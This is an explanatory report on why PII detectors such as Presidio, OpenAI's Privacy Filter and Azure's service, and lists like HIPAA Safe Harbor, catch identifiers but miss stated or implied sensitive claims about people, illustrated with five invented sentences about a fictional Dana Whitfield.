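# Why identifier-based PII detectors miss inferred sensitive claims about people

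## Identifiers, sensitive attributes and claims

A PII detector is a program that searches text for personally identifiable information (PII) and marks what it finds. US government policy defines PII as "information that can be used to distinguish or trace an individual's identity", alone or in combination with other information, and NIST, the US standards institute, repeats this definition in its 2023 guidance on de-identifying government datasets. Common detectors look for identifying details such as names, phone numbers, addresses and account numbers. Microsoft describes the target of its toolkit Presidio as a span, or stretch of text, that can directly identify someone. But much of the information people most want to keep private doesn't directly identify them. For example, the phrase "has bipolar disorder" applies to millions of people, so it can't identify any of them alone.

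Organisations use detectors to mask text before they store it, share it or train a language model on it. Masking replaces each span the detector marks with a placeholder or a blank. A detector can also check what a person or their AI agent is about to publish about someone. In that case the name often has to stay, because a reference or a news report needs to identify its subject to be useful.

### What points to a person

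A direct identifier is a value that points to one person by itself. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022), which presents annotated court cases for testing masking tools, gives full names, mobile numbers, email addresses, bank accounts and medical record numbers as examples.

A quasi-identifier is a value that many people share but that can single someone out in combination with others. The usual example is sex, date of birth and postcode, which Pilán and colleagues report together single out between 63 and 87 per cent of the US population. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, add that the intruder must already know the combination for the person in question, so a birth date in a text helps to find someone only if the intruder can learn whose it is.

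Almost any detail can serve as a quasi-identifier. The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) describe a street on live CCTV where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both, so the two details together identify that person. The line between direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers also depends on the setting. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that a date of birth, normally a quasi-identifier, can work as a direct identifier within a small group. Pilán and colleagues treat the possible types of quasi-identifier as unbounded, which is a problem for any tool that works from a fixed list.

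### What can hurt a person

A sensitive attribute is a fact about a person whose exposure can harm them, such as an illness, a sexual orientation or a debt. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez call it a confidential attribute, while *A Review of Anonymization for Healthcare Data* (2021) uses "sensitive". Legal lists are narrower than the everyday notion. In its guidance *What is special category data?*, the UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), accepts that financial data may be sensitive but leaves it outside the specially protected categories.

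In text, the same detail can be both a sensitive attribute and a quasi-identifier. *A Review of Anonymization for Healthcare Data* defines a quasi-identifier as a set of non-sensitive attributes, so in a table, the columns that help identify a person are separate from those that hold sensitive information. But Pilán and colleagues, who work with text, list the number of someone's criminal convictions among their quasi-identifiers, and later in the same paper use a criminal conviction as their example of a confidential attribute. A rare illness is also both, since it is sensitive and helps identify the person who has it.

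In a table, each person has a row and each attribute a column, and the cell where they meet links the two. In running text, the link is a claim, which is a statement that a particular person has a particular attribute. European regulators have long used a similar unit. The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 4/2007 on the concept of personal data* (2007), from the advisory body that preceded the EDPB, counts "any sort of statements about a person" as personal data. That includes opinions, such as the banking example "Titius is a reliable borrower".

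A claim may be about someone other than the person who wrote it. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) studied Google search data that EU law requires Google's parent, Alphabet, to share with rival search engines. They point out that people search on behalf of relatives, or about public figures and hypothetical situations, so a query about a health condition may not concern the searcher. Longer texts mention more people. Oh and colleagues counted 1,712 people in 675 legal and online documents, about two and a half per document.

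### Five sentences about Dana Whitfield

A stated claim names the attribute, while an implied claim leaves the reader to infer it. The examples are five sentences about an invented person, Dana Whitfield, and are assumed to come from the same document.

| | Sentence | Identifier | Claim | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Call Dana Whitfield on 0113 496 0182." | Full name and phone number | Nothing sensitive, only that Dana answers this number | No sensitive claim |
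| B | "Dana Whitfield has bipolar disorder." | Full name | Dana has a mental illness | Stated |
| C | "She is three months behind on her mortgage." | No direct identifier; "she" refers back to Dana | Dana is in debt | Stated |
| D | "Dana spends every Thursday at the oncology day unit." | First name, with a place and a weekday as quasi-identifiers | Dana has cancer | Implied |
| E | "Her ex-wife kept the flat." | No direct identifier; "her" refers back to Dana | Dana is gay or bisexual | Implied |

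On its own, C could be about any woman with a mortgage. The pronoun reveals her sex, which is a quasi-identifier, and refers to a name in an earlier sentence. Deleting "Dana Whitfield" throughout the document would not change C or E.

The two implied claims differ considerably in strength. D does not include a statement that Dana is ill. She might be a nurse on the unit, or she might drive her father to his treatment. Similarly, the ICO says you can't infer anything about someone's health from a single hospital or GP appointment, because it may be a check-up, but you can reasonably infer something from a list of appointments at an osteopath clinic. "Every Thursday" makes D more like the list of appointments, but Dana still might not be ill.

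E leaves much less room for doubt. According to the ICO, stating that Mr X is married to Mr Y "clearly reveals" the sexual orientation of both men. By that standard, E reveals the orientation of Dana and of her ex-wife, whom the sentence does not name. E does not specify the orientation, and since gay and bisexual both fit, choosing one would be a guess. E also states outright that the marriage ended and that the ex-wife has the flat, so a single short sentence can state some claims and imply others about two people.

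### Learning who, and learning what

Identity disclosure happens when someone correctly links a record or text to the person it is about, and attribute disclosure happens when someone learns a characteristic of a person from the record or text.

In a well-known case of identity disclosure, the internet company AOL released about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users in 2006. As d'Entremont and colleagues recount, AOL had replaced the user identifiers with pseudonyms, but journalists still identified one woman from her searches.

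Attribute disclosure does not require matching a person to their record. Pilán and colleagues imagine a set of anonymized court cases in which everyone of a certain nationality received the same verdict. Anyone who knows that a person of that nationality is in the set can infer that person's verdict without finding out which case is theirs.

The same thing can happen under k-anonymity, a formal rule for protecting tables. The rule requires each combination of quasi-identifier values to occur in at least k records, so an intruder's chance of matching a person to the right record is at most 1/k, or one in five when k is 5. But Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez observe that if all five people in the group have the same illness, the intruder doesn't need to pick the right record to learn it. A group can also reveal information when only some of its members share an illness. In another of Domingo-Ferrer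 and Sánchez's examples, 1 per cent of the people in a dataset have a disease, but half of the people in one group do. Someone who can place a neighbour in that group can raise their estimate of the chance that the neighbour has the disease from 1 to 50 per cent.

Statisticians call this last case inferential disclosure, which means that released data let someone estimate a fact about a person more accurately than they otherwise could. NIST regards identity disclosure and attribute disclosure as high-confidence cases of it. This makes sense mathematically but hides a practical difference. Removing identifiers is the usual remedy for identity disclosure, but it may do nothing to prevent attribute disclosure.

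Identity disclosure can also happen without attribute disclosure. *Privacy by design in big data* (2015) describes an intruder who needs everything in a record to match it to a person, and so learns nothing new from the match. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez call attribute disclosure "arguably the most critical type" and hold that re-identification harms privacy only when it reveals a confidential attribute.

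Pilán and colleagues find that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its American and Chinese counterparts focus mostly on identity disclosure. This is reasonable because, as the EDPB remarks, people who anonymize data for research often want to learn something about its subjects while hiding who they are. A hospital that shares its notes with researchers wants them to see the illnesses, so in B it would mask "Dana Whitfield" and deliberately keep "has bipolar disorder". This is harmless as long as nothing else in the notes identifies Dana.

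The reasoning fails when the name stays in the text. B names its subject, so all the harm of publishing it comes from the attribute it discloses. A tool that guards only against identity disclosure can suggest removing the name, but the writer meant to keep it.

Even when a test shows that people are hard to identify in data stripped of identifiers, it can leave open whether their attributes can be inferred. d'Entremont and colleagues built profiles of 98,501 real people in six countries from public sources, then tried to find their searches in the Google data. They succeeded for 0.094 per cent, below the 0.47 per cent threshold they had set beforehand, and Google's staff confirmed the matches. They judged the risk of identity disclosure insignificant within the limits of their attacks. They also found that the European Commission's anonymization measures do not explicitly cover inferences,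 and that the measures protect the people who typed the searches but not the people the searches were about.

### Where a claim came from

An inferred claim is one that its writer deduced from other information rather than took from the person or a record. "Inferred" describes a claim's origin, while "stated" and "implied" describe its wording. Suppose a colleague sees D in a shared calendar and writes to a friend, "Dana Whitfield has cancer." D only implied the illness, but the colleague's sentence states it. That sentence is an inferred claim, and it is false if Dana is a nurse on the unit.

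Researchers use "attribute inference" to mean a reader working out a person's attributes from text that does not state them. The colleague first did this in private, and the conclusion became an inferred claim when it was written down. The ICO makes a similar distinction in its example of someone who posts that they are at a place of worship. The post alone is unlikely to count as specially protected data about religion, since a visit does not prove a belief. If the social media platform then concludes something about the user's religion, its processing does involve such data.

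The origin of a written claim is hard to recover. B might come from a psychiatrist's letter or from a neighbour's guess based on Dana's moods, and the five words would be the same. Writers sometimes mark a guess with "probably" or "judging by", but a writer who feels sure of a guess has no reason to do so. A human reader may know the writer and wonder whether they were in a position to know, but a detector that receives only the text cannot use that background.

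The EDPB gives an example with the same structure, in which someone infers from "Green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green. The original sentence is anonymous, but the inference is personal data about Connor, and nothing in it shows that it was made without asking him. The EDPB offers several ways to tell whether an inference rests on data about the individual. One can trace how it was drawn, repeat it without that individual's records to see whether the result changes, or show that general knowledge would have been enough. Each of these requires the material behind the sentence, or at least knowledge of the wider population, and a reader who has only "Connor likes green" cannot begin the first two.

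A claim about a person can be personal data even if it is false. The Article 29 Working Party says that information need not be "true or proven" to qualify, and that the rules already foresee incorrect information and give people a right to challenge it. The ICO's guidance used to treat the certainty of an inference as relevant to whether it counted as special category data, but dropped that factor in April 2024. The ICO now asks whether an organisation intends to draw the inference or to treat someone differently because of it. If so, the inference counts as special category data, however confident the organisation is in it.

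The ICO also warns that other people may infer something sensitive "rightly or wrongly", which applies to Dana's case. An employer who reads that she has cancer sees the same sentence whether it came from her doctor or from a colleague who inferred it from the calendar, and may act on it either way.

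## How pattern matching, entity recognition and Presidio work

Most PII detectors combine two methods. Pattern matching finds strings with a fixed shape, such as card numbers. Named-entity recognition (NER) uses a trained model to find names, places and other items with no fixed shape. Presidio uses both, while OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, relies on a trained model even for phone numbers. Developers choose each tool's labels in advance, and the tool can return only stretches of text that it has matched to one of those labels.

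### Patterns, checksums and nearby words

A regular expression is a formula that describes a pattern of characters. The expression `0\d{3} \d{3} \d{4}` matches a zero and three more digits, a space, three digits, another space and four digits. It matches Dana Whitfield's phone number in sentence A, 0113 496 0182, but it would also match a part number in the same format.

Regular-Expressions.info, a reference site for programmers, gives the expression `4[0-9]{12}(?:[0-9]{3})?` for Visa card numbers. It matches a 4 followed by twelve digits and, optionally, three more. The expression rules out numbers of the wrong length but not numbers with a wrong digit. To catch those, a tool needs the Luhn algorithm, a short calculation that no regular expression can perform.

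The algorithm works because the last digit of a card number is a check digit, which depends on all the digits before it. Cisco describes the test in its guide to a filter that stops confidential data from leaving a company. The test doubles every second digit, counting from the right. It then adds up the digits of all the resulting numbers, including those it didn't double, so a 7 that doubles to 14 contributes 1 + 4. The card number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

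Payment companies use the card number 4111 1111 1111 1111 for testing. Doubling every second digit from the right turns the 4 into an 8 and seven of the 1s into 2s, and leaves the other eight 1s unchanged. The total is 8 + (7 × 2) + (8 × 1) = 30, a multiple of 10, so the number passes the Luhn check. Changing the last digit to 2 makes the total 31, and the number fails.

For any first fifteen digits, exactly one final digit makes the Luhn total a multiple of 10, so a random 16-digit number has a one in ten chance of passing. Presidio mistook some 13-digit timestamps for card numbers until a July 2025 release fixed the problem, according to Microsoft Presidio's *Changelog*. Even a valid number may not belong to anyone. The card detector in Purview, Microsoft's compliance software, requires numbers to pass the Luhn test but ignores those that banks reserve for testing, according to Microsoft's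 *Credit card number*.

Phone numbers have no check digit, so tools rely more on the words around them. According to the documentation of Pdftools, which sells document software, the software runs each regular expression, optionally checks the format and checksum of each match, and then raises the match's confidence score if certain words appear nearby. Scores usually range from 0 to 1. Suppose a string shaped like a phone number scores 0.4. If the word "call" is nearby, as in sentence A, the tool might add 0.35 and report 0.75.

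Microsoft's *Transparency note for Personally Identifiable Information (PII)*, which covers the PII detector in its Azure cloud service, gives an example of how detection can depend on surrounding text. An agent asks a customer for a passport number and the customer replies, "Its 123456789, thanks." The detector will not recognise the passport number if the company sends the conversation one line at a time, but it will if the company sends the whole conversation.

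Nearby words only count when a string has already matched a pattern. The word "diagnosed" next to "bipolar disorder" has no effect if no pattern matches "bipolar disorder". Presidio can also match context words too loosely. Its changelog for February 2026 describes a bug in which the context word "lic" matched the middle of "duplicate". The developers added an option to match whole words only, but kept substring matching as the default because it helps with compounds such as "creditcard".

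### One label per word

Patterns don't work for names. "Dana Whitfield" is two capitalised words, but so is "Annual Report". NER deals with this by training a model on text in which the names, places and other items already carry labels. The model then reads new text and gives each word a label of its own. (Strictly speaking, it labels tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

A name can run over several words, so the labels also need to show where each span starts and stops. In the scheme that Privacy Filter uses, B marks the beginning of a span, I the inside, E the end and S a span of a single word. O marks everything outside a span. Sentence B should come out like this:

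| Dana | Whitfield | has | bipolar | disorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-PERSON | E-PERSON | O | O | O |

The tool joins the first two labels into one span, "Dana Whitfield", and labels it as a person. "Bipolar" and "disorder" get the same O label as "has", because O covers everything that isn't on the list.

The model assigns each word a probability for every possible label. Picking the most likely label for each word separately can produce an invalid sequence. Suppose the model gives "Dana" a probability of 0.6 for B, 0.3 for S and 0.1 for O, and gives "Whitfield" 0.5 for O and 0.45 for E. The most likely labels are then B followed by O, which starts a span without ending it.

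A Viterbi decoder solves this by finding the highest-scoring sequence that obeys the rules. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 for B then E, 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for S then O, and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for O then O. The decoder chooses B then E, so the surname stays in the span. Privacy Filter uses this kind of decoder, with extra terms that users can adjust to make it mark more or less text.

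### A sentence's path through Presidio

Presidio has two main parts, an analyzer that finds spans of text and an anonymizer that changes them. Here is how they would process Sentence A, "Call Dana Whitfield on 0113 496 0182."

1. The analyzer loads a language-processing library, by default the open-source spaCy, which splits the sentence into words and runs NER on them.
2. The analyzer runs its recognizers, which are small programs that each look for one or more types of entity. One uses the NER results to find people. Others look for phone numbers, card numbers, email addresses and so on.
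3. Each recognizer reports what it found as a type, a start and end position, and a score. For sentence A, the results should be PERSON from character 5 to character 19 and PHONE_NUMBER from 23 to 36.
4. The analyzer checks the surrounding words and can raise a score, for instance because "Call" appears before the number.
5. If the user has set a threshold, the analyzer drops every result that scores below it.
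6. The anonymizer takes the text and the remaining results, and applies an operation to each span.

The anonymizer usually replaces the span with its label in angle brackets, so sentence A becomes "Call <PERSON> on <PHONE_NUMBER>." Haystack, a toolkit for building applications on language models, documents the same result for a similar sentence about a John Smith. The anonymizer can also delete a span, or encrypt it so that someone with the key can restore it.

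Developers also use Presidio to check chatbot messages. LiteLLM, software that passes requests to language models, can have Presidio check text before the model receives it or after the model answers. LiteLLM then masks what Presidio found or blocks the message, according to LiteLLM's *PII, PHI Masking*.

The anonymizer would change sentence B to "PERSON has bipolar disorder." A user who needs to keep the name can set Presidio not to detect PERSON. The analyzer then detects nothing in sentence B, so the anonymizer leaves it unchanged.

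### What Presidio looks for

Microsoft Presidio's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists 12 worldwide entity types and 30 country-specific ones. All 30 are official or financial numbers, such as US social security numbers, Italian passport numbers and Indian vehicle registration numbers. The worldwide types are people's names, locations, dates and times, phone numbers, email addresses, web addresses, IP addresses, card numbers, international bank account numbers, cryptocurrency wallets, medical licence numbers, and a type called NRP.

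Microsoft defines Presidio's entities as direct identifiers, so even the labels with names that suggest health or money don't cover illness or debt. MEDICAL_LICENSE is a licence number, and UK_NHS is the ten-digit number that the British health service gives a patient. The financial labels cover card and account numbers.

NRP, which stands for "nationality, religious or political group", is the one label close to a sensitive attribute. Religion and political opinions are among the categories that European data protection law specially protects. Presidio should mark "Catholic" in "Dana is a Catholic", but it may well also mark the word in "Dana lives opposite the Catholic primary school", which doesn't reveal anyone's religion. "Dana goes to Mass every Sunday" does indicate Dana's religion, but the words most likely to match a label are "Dana" and "Sunday".

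Microsoft warns users that because Presidio detects information automatically, there is "no guarantee that Presidio will find all sensitive information," and it recommends additional protections. Automatic detection explains why Presidio might overlook an unusual name, but Presidio would miss a debt even if it never made a mistake, because it has no label for debts.

Presidio's developers have started to go beyond the standard list. The March 2026 release added a recognizer for clinical entities, which may mark "bipolar disorder" for users who run it. Microsoft Presidio's *Language Model-based PII/PHI Detection (Experimental Feature)* describes a feature, off by default, that uses a language model for detection, either through Azure or on the user's own computer.

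The examples that come with this feature are again mostly identifiers, including names, email addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers, card numbers and medical licences. Users can write their own prompts and add other types, such as illness or debt. But the language model still works with a list of types named in its settings. The software can group any unknown type under a catch-all label, GENERIC_PII_ENTITY, and by default it also requires a score of at least 0.5.

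It isn't entirely clear who runs Presidio now. Its authors came from a Microsoft engineering team, but it is "not an official Microsoft product", according to Microsoft Presidio's repository. Version 2.2.362 of the analyzer, from March 2026, came from Microsoft's account on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to Microsoft Presidio's *Presidio Analyzer package* on the package index PyPI. The newest release listed in piwheels' *presidio-anonymizer* is 2.2.364, from 22 July 2026. In August 2026, beam's *data-privacy-stack/presidio*, an entry in a directory of AI tools, listed the code under another account. The code had changed four days earlier, so the project was active, but the entry has no information about why the account is different or what Microsoft's current role is.

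### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

Privacy Filter is a free model that can run on a laptop or in a web browser. OpenAI presents it as an improvement on tools with fixed rules, which work well for narrow formats but often miss subtler personal information. OpenAI designed it to use the surrounding text to distinguish a private person's details from public information that should stay.

OpenAI (2026) describes the design in a model card, the document that accompanies a released model. OpenAI first trained a small language model to predict the next token, as it does for chatbots. It then replaced the part that predicts tokens with one that predicts labels, and trained the result on labelled examples. It also let the model use the tokens after the current one as well as those before. The training text came from public datasets and synthetic examples, and a GPT-5 family model added labels where the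 public data lacked them.

The model has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it uses only about 50 million of them for each token because each of its eight layers sends the token to only four of its 128 small sub-networks. The model can take in 128,000 tokens at once, roughly the length of a book, but within a layer it compares each token only with the 128 tokens on either side.

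OpenAI's Privacy Filter has eight labels. Each has B, I, E and S versions, which together with O make 33 classes (8 × 4 + 1). The model outputs one number per class for every token. No class represents an illness, a sexual orientation or a debt. The table below compares the eight labels with Presidio's standard list.

| Information | Presidio's standard list | Privacy Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Name | PERSON | private_person |
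| Phone number or email address | PHONE_NUMBER, EMAIL_ADDRESS | private_phone, private_email |
| Web or IP address | URL, IP_ADDRESS | private_url |
| Place | LOCATION | private_address |
| Date or time | DATE_TIME | private_date |
| Account, card or official number | CREDIT_CARD, IBAN_CODE, CRYPTO, MEDICAL_LICENSE and 30 country-specific types | account_number |
| Password or access key | None | secret |
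| Nationality, religion or politics | NRP | None |
| Illness | None | None |
| Sexual orientation | None | None |
| Debt | None | None |

Presidio's DATE_TIME covers any date, whereas OpenAI's private_date is meant only for a date of birth or another date that identifies a private person. The model seems to be less strict than that definition. OpenAI's announcement includes a sample email whose masked version hides a product launch date, 18 September 2026, as private_date, although that date doesn't identify anyone.

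OpenAI tested Privacy Filter mainly on PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic dataset in several languages. OpenAI reports that Privacy Filter found 98.0 per cent of the labelled items (recall) and that 94.0 per cent of what it marked was correct (precision). The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the two, was 96.0 per cent.

OpenAI then corrected the dataset and got an F1 score of 97.4 per cent. A newer model, GPT-5.4, reviewed the spans that Privacy Filter had marked but the dataset had not, and judged about 10,000 of them to be real PII. Human reviewers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with them all. This is a reasonable way to repair an imperfect dataset, but it can't reveal personal information that both the dataset and Privacy Filter missed. For example, an illness mentioned in one of the texts wouldn't affect the score.

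OpenAI also tested Privacy Filter on SPY, a synthetic dataset of medical consultations and legal questions. The model's F1 score was only 54.5 per cent at first, partly because SPY's labels cover only details about the person asking the question, while Privacy Filter also marked details about other people. After OpenAI trained the model further on a tenth of SPY's training examples, the score rose to 96.2 per cent. But the labels are limited to names, usernames, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, identity numbers and web addresses, so a tool could get a perfect score without marking any of the illnesses mentioned in the consultations.

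OpenAI also used synthetic English examples to test how much Privacy Filter depends on nearby clues. The model found 31.8 per cent of phone numbers that appeared alone, 91.9 per cent when a clue such as "This is my home landline number" came before the number, and 57.4 per cent when the clue came after it.

Privacy Filter did worse when the clue was far from the information it identified. In one set of examples, the writer says that "marigold" will refer to an electricity account number, then gives the number much later, labeled only "marigold". Privacy Filter found fewer of these numbers as the distance increased. OpenAI suggests that such examples were too rare in the training data.

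In the model card, OpenAI also acknowledges that Privacy Filter "will only identify PII spans that match the trained label taxonomy and definitions". Users can't add a label while running the model and have to train it further. OpenAI designed the model to prioritise personal identifiers and often preserve context that isn't strongly linked to a person. It advises against treating the model as a guarantee of anonymity and recommends human review in medical, legal and financial settings.

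### Labels for illness in commercial services

The PII detector in Microsoft's Azure recognises names, organisations, addresses, phone numbers, financial account numbers and government identification numbers, among other things. Microsoft advises customers to check the detector's categories, because their data may include personal information those categories don't cover.

Microsoft's *Azure Language Text PII redaction*, a catalogue page for the service, gives "financial, medical, personal identifiers" as examples of the categories. The transparency note describes the financial categories as account numbers or codes, though a customer might expect the catalogue's wording to cover debts and diagnoses. Customers can also limit detection to protected health information (PHI), the American legal term for health information that can be tied to a patient. The PHI types are a subset of the ordinary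 PII types, so this setting shortens the list of labels and adds none for illnesses, even though its name suggests it would find them.

Recent additions to the service have also been identifiers. Microsoft's release notes list four new types from 2025: dates of birth, bank account numbers, passport numbers and driving licence numbers.

Microsoft has labels for illness, but in a separate service. Its *Supported Text Analytics for health entity categories* lists labels for diagnoses, symptoms such as chest pain or a headache, the severity of a condition, and medication. The service should mark "bipolar disorder" in sentence B. A customer who wants to find illnesses would need to know that the service exists, run it alongside the PII detector and decide what to do with the results.

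Google's Sensitive Data Protection also offers a detector for medical terms, in the same catalogue as its detectors for names and numbers. Amazon, like Microsoft, handles identifiers and medical conditions in separate services. The PII feature of Amazon Comprehend detects identifiers, and Comprehend Medical detects medical conditions. Commercial software can therefore mark a named illness if the customer has turned on the right service and labels.

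This choice matters when a company treats an empty result as a sign that a document is safe. In one of Microsoft's examples, a company labels a document "public" if the detector finds no PII, "confidential" if it finds US addresses and phone numbers, and "highly confidential" if it finds bank routing numbers. That company would probably label a document "public" if it contained only the sentence "Her ex-wife kept the flat."

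In another of Microsoft's examples, a company hides everything except the customer's name from its support staff. If the customer record included the note "three months behind on her mortgage", the detector would probably hide the phone number and address but leave the name and the note.

### What the tools should find in the five sentences

The next table shows the outputs expected for the five sentences about Dana, based on the tools' documentation. The tools were not run on these sentences, and in practice they could miss information they should detect or flag text they shouldn't. "Patterns alone" means regular expressions for items such as phone numbers and email addresses, without NER. The last column assumes a service with medical labels, such as Microsoft's Text Analytics for health.

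| Sentence | Patterns alone | Presidio, standard list | Privacy Filter | Service with medical labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Call Dana Whitfield on 0113 496 0182." | The phone number | "Dana Whitfield" as PERSON; the number as PHONE_NUMBER | "Dana Whitfield" as private_person; the number as private_phone | No illness |
| B. "Dana Whitfield has bipolar disorder." | Nothing | "Dana Whitfield" as PERSON | "Dana Whitfield" as private_person | "bipolar disorder" as a diagnosis |
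| C. "She is three months behind on her mortgage." | Nothing | Perhaps "three months" as DATE_TIME | Nothing | No illness |
| D. "Dana spends every Thursday at the oncology day unit." | Nothing | "Dana" as PERSON; probably "Thursday" as DATE_TIME | "Dana" as private_person; perhaps "Thursday" as private_date | No diagnosis, but perhaps the unit as a place of care |
| E. "Her ex-wife kept the flat." | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | No illness |

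Presidio and Privacy Filter should handle sentence A well, since the only details to hide in it are identifiers. In B, they should find the name but leave the illness unmasked. In C, Presidio may mark "three months" because its DATE_TIME label covers periods as well as dates. The masked sentence would then be "She is DATE_TIME behind on her mortgage", which hides how far behind Dana is but not that she is behind.

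D is the most awkward case. Presidio should turn it into something like "PERSON spends every DATE_TIME at the oncology day unit," which removes the weekday but keeps "oncology day unit," the words that suggest cancer. Presidio's LOCATION label covers politically or geographically defined places, such as cities, countries and bodies of water, and an unnamed hospital unit isn't one.

Privacy Filter is harder to predict here. OpenAI defines private_address as "a specific location or address associated with a private person", and a hospital unit Dana visits every week arguably fits. But in its main test, OpenAI matched this label to parts of an address, such as buildings, streets, cities and postcodes, and to map coordinates. That makes the model less likely to flag "oncology day unit".

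The medical service finds the diagnosis in B because B names it. In D it might label the unit as a place of care, but that label would be equally correct if Dana worked there as a nurse. None of the four columns lists anything for E, which contains no medical term and reveals Dana's orientation through "ex-wife", an ordinary word for a relative.

### What a lower threshold can change

An obvious way to catch what a detector misses is to make it more sensitive by lowering its threshold. According to Microsoft, the detector then misses fewer real entities but also marks more text that isn't PII. A lower threshold helps with uncertain cases, such as an unfamiliar surname or a phone number with no words around it.

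It can't help with a debt. Let L be the tool's list of labels. For a given text, the tool produces a set of candidates C, and each candidate is a triple (s, l, p), where s is a span, l is a label from L and p is a score. With a threshold t, the tool returns

R(t) = {(s, l, p) in C : p ≥ t}.

Lowering t can only add candidates already in C, all of which have labels from L. If L has no label for debt, R(t) contains no results labeled as debt, even when t is zero.

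Privacy Filter has no single threshold of this kind, but its decoder settings have a similar effect. Users can set the decoder to start and extend spans more readily, which masks more text. With such settings, the model might mask "oncology day unit" by mislabeling it as part of an address, but it would also mask harmless text elsewhere. The address label would give someone reading the output no reason to think that the sentence was about Dana's health.

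## Where the lists of identifiers came from

Many of the labels that detectors use today come from two older lines of work. Hospitals needed to share medical records without naming patients, and computer scientists wanted software that could find names in news stories. The hospitals wanted to keep the illnesses in the records, and the news researchers had no particular reason to look for them. Privacy law in Europe and California covers much more than either group's list, including some facts that a text only implies.

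### The Safe Harbor rule

The best-known list of identifiers is in the privacy rules under HIPAA, the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. The rules limit what hospitals, doctors and health insurers can do with protected health information (PHI). *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), defines PHI as information that relates to someone's health, care or payment for care, and that identifies the person or could reasonably help someone do so. A phone book isn't PHI because it doesn't relate to health, but a name becomes PHI when it appears with an indication that the person was treated at a certain clinic.

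PHI is close to what this report calls a claim because it connects a person to a fact about their health. An organisation could break that connection by deleting either the health fact or the details that identify the person, and HIPAA's Safe Harbor method deletes the identifying details.

To use Safe Harbor, an organisation must remove 18 kinds of identifier, which eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, a continuously updated online version of US federal regulations, lists as follows:

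- names, places smaller than a state, dates more specific than a year, and ages over 89
- phone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
- social security, medical record, health plan, account, licence, vehicle and device numbers
- web addresses and IP addresses
- fingerprints and other biometric identifiers, and photographs of the face
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

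HIPAA's list covers identifiers of the patient and of the patient's relatives, employers and household members, but it doesn't include diagnoses, treatments or test results. HHS explains that removing identifiers supports research and policy assessment, which is why a hospital would mask the name in sentence B and keep the diagnosis. HIPAA's privacy rules then no longer restrict the data, although HHS accepts that a very small risk of identification remains.

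Safe Harbor also requires that the organisation have no "actual knowledge" that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient. According to HHS, removing the listed identifiers isn't enough if, for example, a record describes the patient as a former president of the state university. It also isn't enough if a patient gave birth to an unusually large number of children at once and the hospital knows the birth was in the news.

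Safe Harbor's actual knowledge condition is narrow. HHS defines actual knowledge as clear and direct knowledge. Because HHS wanted Safe Harbor to be a simple method, reading studies of how researchers re-identify patients doesn't by itself give an organisation actual knowledge. The condition also concerns only who the patient is. A hospital can know that a note reveals a mental illness and still meet the condition, provided it doesn't know of a way to identify the patient.

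The same rules apply to free text, such as a doctor's notes, but require more judgement there. According to HHS, a hospital must delete a remark that the patient is executive vice president of the state university. It may keep "Newark, NJ" on its own in intake notes, because it isn't clear whether it refers to the patient's address, a previous clinic or the site of a car accident. A detector with a fixed set of labels would probably mark Newark as a place and leave the job title.

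People now apply this approach well beyond hospitals. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) describes the usual treatment of chatbot conversations as removing names, contact details and explicit demographic statements, and cites Safe Harbor as one of its models. Researchers have also used the list in prompts. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for anonymization tools, mentions earlier researchers who gave GPT-4 the HIPAA guidelines and asked it to de-identify medical text.

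### From rules to training data

To train a model to detect the items on a legal list, someone has to mark every example of each item in real text. *Annotating Longitudinal Clinical Narratives for De-identification* (2015), by Amber Stubbs and Özlem Uzuner, describes an influential collection of clinical notes marked this way, the 2014 i2b2/UTHealth corpus. It contains 1,304 records of 296 patients with diabetes. The annotators started from HIPAA's list and added doctors' names, hospitals, professions, whole dates including years, and ages below 90. The organisers then replaced the real identifiers with realistic invented ones and released the notes to researchers, with the patients' illnesses still in them.

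The organisers treated illness as a separate task. In a second part of the same competition, teams searched the notes for heart disease and its risk factors, such as high blood pressure, obesity and smoking. A researcher building a de-identification tool would use the annotations from the first part, not the ones for heart disease.

In the de-identification annotations, "diabetes" gets the O label, the label for words outside every listed type, every time it appears. A model trained on these annotations is given many examples of illnesses and learns from each one to leave illnesses unmarked.

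CoNLL-2003, a competition that Erik Tjong Kim Sang and Fien De Meulder organised in 2003, used English stories from Reuters and German newspaper articles. Its four labels were people, places, organisations and miscellaneous names, such as nationalities and events. These labels are useful for finding out who did what in the news, but the competition wasn't about privacy. It still became part of privacy research. Krčo and colleagues list it among earlier benchmarks for text anonymization, and say that named entity recognition (NER) has long been the dominant way to remove sensitive information from text.

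The table compares the three lists.

| | Safe Harbor | 2014 i2b2/UTHealth, de-identification labels | CoNLL-2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Patients, relatives, employers and household members | Patients and doctors, plus usernames | Anyone named |
| Places | Those smaller than a state | Also states, countries and hospitals | Any named place |
| Dates and ages | Dates more specific than a year; ages over 89 | All dates and ages | None |
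| Contact details and official numbers | Yes | Yes | None |
| Occupation | Only if it identifies the person | Yes | None |
| Illness, sexual orientation or debt | None | None | None |

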